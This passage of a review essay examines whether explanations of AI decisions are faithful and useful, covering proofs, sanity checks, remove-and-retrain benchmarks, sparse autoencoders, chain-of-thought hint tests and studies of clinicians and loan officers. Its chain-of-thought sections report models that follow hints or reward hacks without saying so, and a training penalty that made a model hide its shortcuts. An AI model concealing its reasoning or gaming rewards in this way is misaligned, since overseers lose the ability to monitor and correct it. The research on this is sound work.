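With both set to 0.05, N is 738, however many parts the input has. Estimating the rate needs only black-box access, and the rate is the kind of additional information that Günther and colleagues want explanations to include. But a high rate doesn't rule out a rare addition that would reverse the decision.

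With white-box access, software can sometimes prove that there is no such exception. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses programs that verify neural networks to find a minimal sufficient explanation. This is a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take within a chosen range. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. For A, the set is her savings alone. Such proofs are hard to compute for large networks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites results that many such tasks are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow.

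Querying or verifying one model also shows nothing about the next version. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on the other one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ranking every feature against every other) at once. The paper proposes averaging over many models, which gives interchangeable features a stable tie. But only one of those models refused B, and that model may have relied mostly on her savings.

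### Using a simple model from the start

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same function, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for a tenth of cases, the reader can't tell whether a particular case is one of them.

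Rudin also rejects the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for:

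- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The comparison is a good argument against buying COMPAS but a weaker one against neural networks. As Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

Later comparisons suggest that simpler models sometimes perform slightly worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable sum of curves. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper also built predictors out of the black box's explanations and found that they lost little accuracy, so it favours keeping the black box and explaining it. But B can't tell from a small average loss whether her own explanation is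 right.

A simple model can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes that such models need more computation and expertise, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile to avoid a flawed decision when the stakes are high. She proposes forbidding black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring their sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

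Some philosophers reject her premise that an explanation has to match the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't describe how they reached their judgments. They argue that a doctor can still gain what they call functional understanding, which includes predicting how the output would change with the input. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee this. Oh's defence fits the proofs better, because it treats explanations as hypotheses to test. Given her 0.5 points for income, B could ask the lender to score her again with a higher income, and that one query would show how her score changes.

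Günther and colleagues' results partly support Rudin, since they show that explanations of single decisions are reliable only when the model is known to be simple in some respect. But a model can meet this condition without being readable. If a network with millions of parameters has limited gradients and curvature, its gradients would be informative even though nobody could follow its calculations. Developers who can't use a readable model could aim to limit its gradients and curvature instead.

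Rudin's choice may no longer be available for language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares her objections to post-hoc explanations but notes that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes making the decision with a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. In a benefits office, a language model would read the application and propose values for variables such as income and residency. The Bayesian network would check these values for consistency and calculate the result, and a language model would put the result into words.

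An applicant could then challenge a particular variable or probability. But a language model would still have to turn the text into variables, and Leonelli calls this step the least certain part of the design. If the model misread someone's income as a plausible but wrong figure, the decision could be wrong even if the rest of the reasoning were entirely open to inspection.

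## Tests on models where the right explanation is known

Proofs establish what can go wrong for some model in a broad class, but they don't measure how well explanation methods work on trained networks. To measure that, researchers build or alter a model so that they know what causes its output, which they don't know for an ordinary network. They then check whether the explanation finds that cause.

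The "right answer" can be either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction, a distinction made in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). Suppose the lender simulates applicants whose repayment depends only on savings, but the network it trains also learns to use the branch code. An explanation that names the branch code describes the network correctly, even though the branch code has no effect on whether the simulated applicants repay. An applicant needs to know what influenced the network, but someone who has only simulated the data can be certain of what determined repayment, not of what the network uses.

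### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. They didn't know the correct heatmap, but any heatmap that depended on the learned weights had to change.

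They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network. The cat's stripes that Selvaraju and colleagues recovered by adding guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM may therefore have come from the photograph rather than the classifier.

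In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map, when calculated on signed values, fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because each attribution depends on the pixel's distance from the baseline as well as on the gradient. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background would be visible in the map even if the network had never been trained.

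The test itself has a weakness because its result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's heatmap may trace that object, because there is nothing else to trace. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good heatmap then has to highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. Guided backpropagation may pick out the object that matters while taking the heatmap's details from the picture. If so, it could reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong object, but not which part of the right object a classifier uses.

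### Removing features and retraining

A common way to score an explanation is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But a photograph with pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so lost information explained only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

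Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the attributions from one method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall for a random ranking and for an edge filter. A better explanation should cause a steeper fall.

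Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Retraining also means that the test measures a different network from the one the attributions came from. In the lender example, past applicants' income and savings always matched. If the lender replaces everyone's savings with the average and retrains, the new network can predict just as well from income. The test would then rate savings as unimportant, although the original network gave them twice the weight of income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features. They remove more and more of the input, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once every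 copy of the information is gone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test is also biased towards blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. A new network can fill in scattered deleted pixels from their neighbours, but using a blurry map deletes whole patches. A method can therefore score well because of the texture of its heatmaps.

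Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran the test on two real tables, using census records to predict income and credit-card customer records to predict default. The five methods performed almost identically. Accuracy, averaged over removals of up to half the features, ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data. Integrated Gradients did best on the income data and LIME on the credit data. For four of the methods, removing the top 5 to 10% of features from the income data slightly raised accuracy, perhaps because the retrained network switched to correlated features. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, but he did not include a random ranking, so the results can't show that any of them beat chance.

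### Planted spurious signals

An examiner looking for a spurious signal wants to know whether an explanation would reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers, including some for X-rays, on data in which they had added an artefact to one class, such as a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They confirmed that the classifiers relied on the artefact, then tried feature attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of the most influential training examples.

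An examiner who suspects that a classifier relies on the tag can add it to a test image and check whether the heatmap highlights it. An examiner without that suspicion has to notice something odd in the explanations of ordinary images, which may not contain the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found the methods ineffective without a prior suspicion, especially for the blur, which has no outline for a heatmap to pick out. The methods also highlighted an artefact in classifiers that did not depend on it.

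TCAV has the same limitation, since somebody must think of a concept before testing for it. Unsuspected influences are easier to find in tabular data. If the lender's network relied on the branch code, the code would have its own line in the attribution even if nobody had suspected it, provided the baseline allowed the code to vary.

A planted signal is simpler than most real ones, because it is a single mark associated with one class and the researchers know exactly what they added. A hospital's real classifier might rely a little on the brightness of one scanner, a little on how nurses position very ill patients and a little on the tag, with no single signal deciding any case. A method that misses a planted tag is unlikely to identify the signals in such a mixture, so failing these tests is strong evidence against a method. Passing them is weaker evidence in its favour, because a method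 that finds one obvious mark may still miss several faint ones.

### Benchmarks with an answer for every case

Newer benchmarks give the correct explanation for each individual decision. Katakam generated three datasets with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the label. In one, the label depended on a weighted sum, in another on curved functions of a few features, and in the last mainly on products of two features. He compared four established methods with his own, AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient to keep the directions in which the model's score varies most across the training data. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the correct explanation, where 1 is perfect.

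| Method | Weighted sum | Curved functions | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

No method was best on every measure in every setting. LIME was best at identifying the top features for the weighted sum, and SHAP was best by a thousandth for the curved functions. LIME did much worse on the other two sets, as one would expect from a linear surrogate.

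Katakam also measured how much of each attribution went to irrelevant features. For the curved functions, it was 62% for LIME, 41% for SHAP and 24% for AGOP-IxG. The known answer describes how he generated the labels, and the network may have used the features differently. The training labels contained random errors, and the network reproduced them all, so it had memorised the errors and may well have used irrelevant features to do it. Part of SHAP's 41% could then be an accurate account of the network, and AGOP-IxG's filter could be removing a real dependence. Katakam leaves out cases the network got wrong because it may have used other features there, but the same could be true of cases it got right.

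Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by deriving the correct explanation from the model itself. They extend a benchmark of artificial birds assembled from parts such as wings and beaks. A program can remove the wings without leaving a hole, so the change in the model's output fairly measures how much the wings mattered. They build similar tests for black-and-white pictures, time series and tables with three features, and score nine methods by how closely their attributions match the measured effects, again with 1 as a perfect match.

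On tables, plain gradients scored 0.98 and LIME 0.56. On pictures, no method scored above 0.38. On time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and averages the results, scored highest at 0.52. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 there, which may be partly due to its settings, since it treated every time step as a separate feature and used a small set of replacement values. Rankings also depended on the measure. On pictures, LIME came last by closeness of match but first, with 0.93 out of 1, by how well it separated relevant regions from irrelevant ones.

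A benchmark of this kind also favours methods that answer one particular question. It removes one part at a time, which is occlusion, so applicant A's Shapley values would score lower even though they exactly answer a different question. A lender choosing a method from a benchmark ranking should first check that the benchmark tests the question its applicants ask. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real data.

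### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models, with others trained on networks of the same design with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature that the autoencoders found, and the researchers scored how well the label predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

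A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Texas" and a language model can label it. Because this structure comes from the text, a readable label is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. A report on a model's features should therefore include the same scores for a randomised copy.

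Other researchers compared autoencoders with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 113 labelled datasets. The tests used few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data, because a good set of features ought to help in these conditions. Classifiers built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over the best probes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that an autoencoder was worse at detecting concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models than a simpler method, which takes the average activation with the concept present and subtracts the average without it.

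A bank that wants to flag invented figures and has labelled examples should therefore try a probe first. But to train a probe, someone has to name the concept and label the examples, and people use autoencoders largely to find concepts that nobody has named. The comparisons don't test how well autoencoders do this. In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's "Texas" features with "California" ones and got "Sacramento". That is better evidence for internal features than any score for readable labels, because swapping the features changed the model's answer.

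### Hints in the prompt

To test a chain of thought, the researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a planted hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The hint is like the branch manager's remark about applicant B, except that the researcher controls it.

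In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model biased prompts. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

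Those models predated training for long reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models with such training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. With further reinforcement learning, the rate rose only modestly and then levelled off. Models trained in settings where a hint led to an undeserved reward learned to use the hint but generally mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

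*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, the newest from late 2025 and early 2026. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

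The improvement since 2025 is smaller than these figures suggest. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test, against 39% in the old one. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition has a large effect, as his two ways of scoring the same answers show:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a judge model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
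|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge model had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint for its answer. The other procedure began with a keyword search, which a chain could pass by mentioning the professor and then arguing for the answer on other grounds. In nearly half the cases where the professor's view changed the answer, the judge did not find that the chain relied on that view, though the chain usually mentioned the professor. A loan officer who reads "the branch manager expects a refusal, but let me look at the figures" would also have difficulty telling whether the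 explanation relied on the manager's view.

Even an acknowledged hint may never reach the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the final answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. In Young's data, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. This difference matters for products that withhold the chain or replace it with a summary.

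The planted cause can be reasoning in the chain of thought itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted their own reasoning into models' chains of thought. This reliably changed the answers, which is good evidence that chains of thought can influence what models do. But the models rarely reported the inserted reasoning as an influence, and almost never did so when it was extreme.

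Tests that use hints share the limits of those that use planted tags, and they may overstate how much a chain of thought reveals. A hint is a sentence in the prompt, so a model can easily quote it. A model that marked applicants down for their neighbourhood because of a pattern in its training data would have no such sentence to quote. The tests may also understate how much a chain of thought reveals, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, whereas complicated cheating may need steps that the model has to write out.

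### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally tested this in a small run that did not contribute to any released model. A penalty meant for reward hacking also acted on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. Google discussed the effects when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

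According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates the fall in the number of shortcuts the model disclosed. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46.

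In a comparable run where the chain of thought was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though it is only one comparison between small runs. The figures also cover only shortcuts that can be recognised from the finished solution. A developer who judged the penalised run by the chain of thought alone would have seen mentions of hacking fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

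## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people cases with known answers, varying the help they get from an AI system and counting how many cases they get right.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To test whether explanations help its loan officers judge who will repay, the lender could give past applications to three groups of officers. The first group sees only the applications, the second also sees the network's predictions, and the third sees the predictions with explanations. If the third group does better than the first, the reason may be that the network predicts well. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the lender has to compare the third group with the second.

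*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three conditions with six ophthalmologists, who looked for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The explanation was a set of boxes around the patches that contributed most to the network's output. The doctors classified 61.1% of the images correctly on their own, 75.8% with the network's prediction, and 78.6% with both the prediction and the boxes. The prediction alone accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 points gained, which the study could not have shown without the middle condition. The remaining 2.8 points could be due to chance. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the paper.

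### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. The meta-analysis reports differences between groups' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People who saw predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, and 0.09 higher than people who saw only the predictions (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be 0.9 points.

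Even this small figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant, and its interval of −0.04 to 0.14 is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

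No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions differed significantly from zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly from one another. On this evidence, a lender has no good reason to choose attributions over the other two.

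Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit. Results may also vary less between studies than the conflicting papers suggest. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, most of the inconsistency between studies disappeared, and the average effect was still only 0.10.

The meta-analysis measured only how often people classified cases correctly, so it could not show whether explanations saved time. It also excluded studies in which people saw the explanation after deciding, to help them learn for later cases.

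### Feedback on results

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people assisted by AI did worse, on average, than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. For example, loan officers might judge 60% of cases correctly on their own and 75% with the help of a network that judges 80% correctly by itself. The help improves the officers' decisions, but the lender would do better to use the network alone.

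Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and argued that most had given people little chance to learn. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

When people had explanations but no such feedback, their joint performance with the AI was 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, and the interval excluded zero. When they had both, it was 0.3 above, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference. They suggest that an explanation directs people's attention to the relevant features of a case, and that people then learn from feedback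 when to trust the AI.

This would be useful to know when designing a system, but the evidence is indirect. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The figure of −0.31 also doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse than predictions alone, because it comes from a different comparison.

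### Medical trials

Studies of whether explanations help doctors have had mixed results. Doctors might get more out of explanations than the online volunteers in many experiments, because doctors know what a relevant feature looks like. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the eight with a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans on their own, then with a prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap did not.

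Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, got a similar result with 116 clinicians. Their system named the features that suggested melanoma, such as an irregular pattern of lines, and marked them on the image. The table compares the two studies with the one on eye disease:

| Participants | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
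|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ophthalmologists | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 116 clinicians diagnosing skin lesions | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |

In the skin-lesion study, the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but accuracy barely changed. A hospital that asked its doctors whether the explanations were helpful could easily overestimate how much they improved accuracy.

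A second experiment from the same line of research did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% when the explanation was added. The researchers offer several reasons for the different result: the classifier was more accurate, the system displayed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence along the way.

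The gain is statistically significant but small. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. Everyone saw the images first with the prediction and later with the explanation, so practice may have contributed. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but the studies they cite are about radiology. A true gain of about 2 points would be consistent with both dermatology results, so they are less contradictory than they look.

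Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions found a positive effect. But this count mixes comparisons with unaided doctors and with doctors who saw a prediction. One of their positive examples is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions

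An explanation can change how people respond to an AI system without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separate two responses. Agreement is how often people accept a prediction that is right. Recovery is how often they reject a prediction that is wrong and find the right answer themselves. If the AI is right with probability p, then:

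`accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery`

An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing raises agreement and lowers recovery. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a rise of 3 points in agreement and a fall of 7 points in recovery leave the overall accuracy of people's decisions unchanged.

Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment with 320 people by Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants used a few facts to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, while others also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

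People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw the predictions alone. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them more accurate.

Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so feedback and explanations together are not always enough to stop people from relying on wrong predictions. But each person made only 20 decisions after a short practice, which may be too few to learn when to distrust the model. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so we can't tell whether feedback reduced this reliance.

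Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap, and they could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly moved after they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

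In a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, the researchers assigned 100 students to different forms of help. Students given written explanations recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each answer. With 20 students in each group, the differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance.

### Written explanations that helped

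Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. The written explanations came either from ChatGPT-5 or from human experts:

| Help | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
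| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself, which is easier than checking a verbal account of a visual pattern. But the puzzle and logic experiments also used different AI models, and each group had only 20 students.

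Jacovi and Goldberg warned that better decisions by people who see an explanation are weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. A sound argument can help a student whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

Step-by-step arguments may help doctors too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. Of the other three, one received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one received its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and one received a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

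The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point difference may come from better advice rather than from the explanation, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, and the results still favoured the step-by-step reasoning. But when they looked only at cases where the outputs in all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The result is promising, but it would be more convincing if every group had received the same diagnoses.

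The list of five diagnoses had a clearer drawback. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, with or without the reasoning, did so in 25 to 31% of cases. Doctors use such lists in their own work to avoid settling on an answer too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

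### A deliberately biased model

In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the common hope that an explanation will expose a faulty model. They asked 457 American clinicians to work out why patients in written cases were struggling to breathe. Some of the predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays as explanations.

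The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have reduced this drop slightly, but the difference was not significant.

Few other medical studies have explicitly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found only six among their 51, and the results varied. In one, the researchers deliberately chose wrong predictions, and clinicians went along with 86% of them. In another, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. The two studies that found a benefit used systems designed to counter overreliance, one of which presented contrasting explanations.

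### From one session to months of oversight

A loan officer who oversees the lender's neural network might review thousands of decisions over several months, far more than the participants in these experiments did. The officer might learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, but only by finding out about the mistakes. The lender doesn't learn of a default until months after approving the loan, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer would therefore rarely get the prompt feedback that was associated with better results in Berger and colleagues' analysis.

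Errors are also much more common in experiments than they would be in a good system. Djoumessi and colleagues chose images so that the network was wrong on 25% of them, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on 40% of the logic questions. Frequent errors let researchers measure people's responses in a short session. If the lender's network were wrong in 1% of cases, an officer who reviewed 30 decisions would have a 74% chance of seeing no errors. People who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how many errors an overseer would catch after months of nearly perfect predictions.

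In the study of eye disease, the boxes reduced the average decision time from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds, which would save about 70 minutes over 1,000 images. The doctors also became faster on images that the network had classified wrongly. The researchers found no loss of accuracy on those images, but each doctor saw only 15 of them with the boxes. The boxes may have helped the doctors find the relevant spots sooner, or led them to search the rest of the image less carefully. Less careful searching would be dangerous in a long-running screening programme, and a short test could easily miss it.

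Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations in real time during clinical work. In that study, 45 physicians in an emergency department received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses. The study had no group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show what the heatmaps contributed. The result is still a reason to doubt that even a well-established gain in a reading test would carry over to a busy hospital.

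An overseer also has to notice when a system is failing systematically, which these experiments did not measure. For example, the network might start to misjudge applicants from one branch while each refusal still came with a reasonable explanation. An officer could judge most individual cases correctly and never see the pattern. To test this kind of oversight, researchers could randomly assign teams to work with or without explanations for several months, introduce a fault partway through and measure how long each team took to report it.

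## Reports from explanations in everyday use

In an organisation, an explanation is used only if someone wants it, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides who sees it. In the first interview studies, the person who wanted an explanation was usually the one who had built the model.

### Who reads explanations

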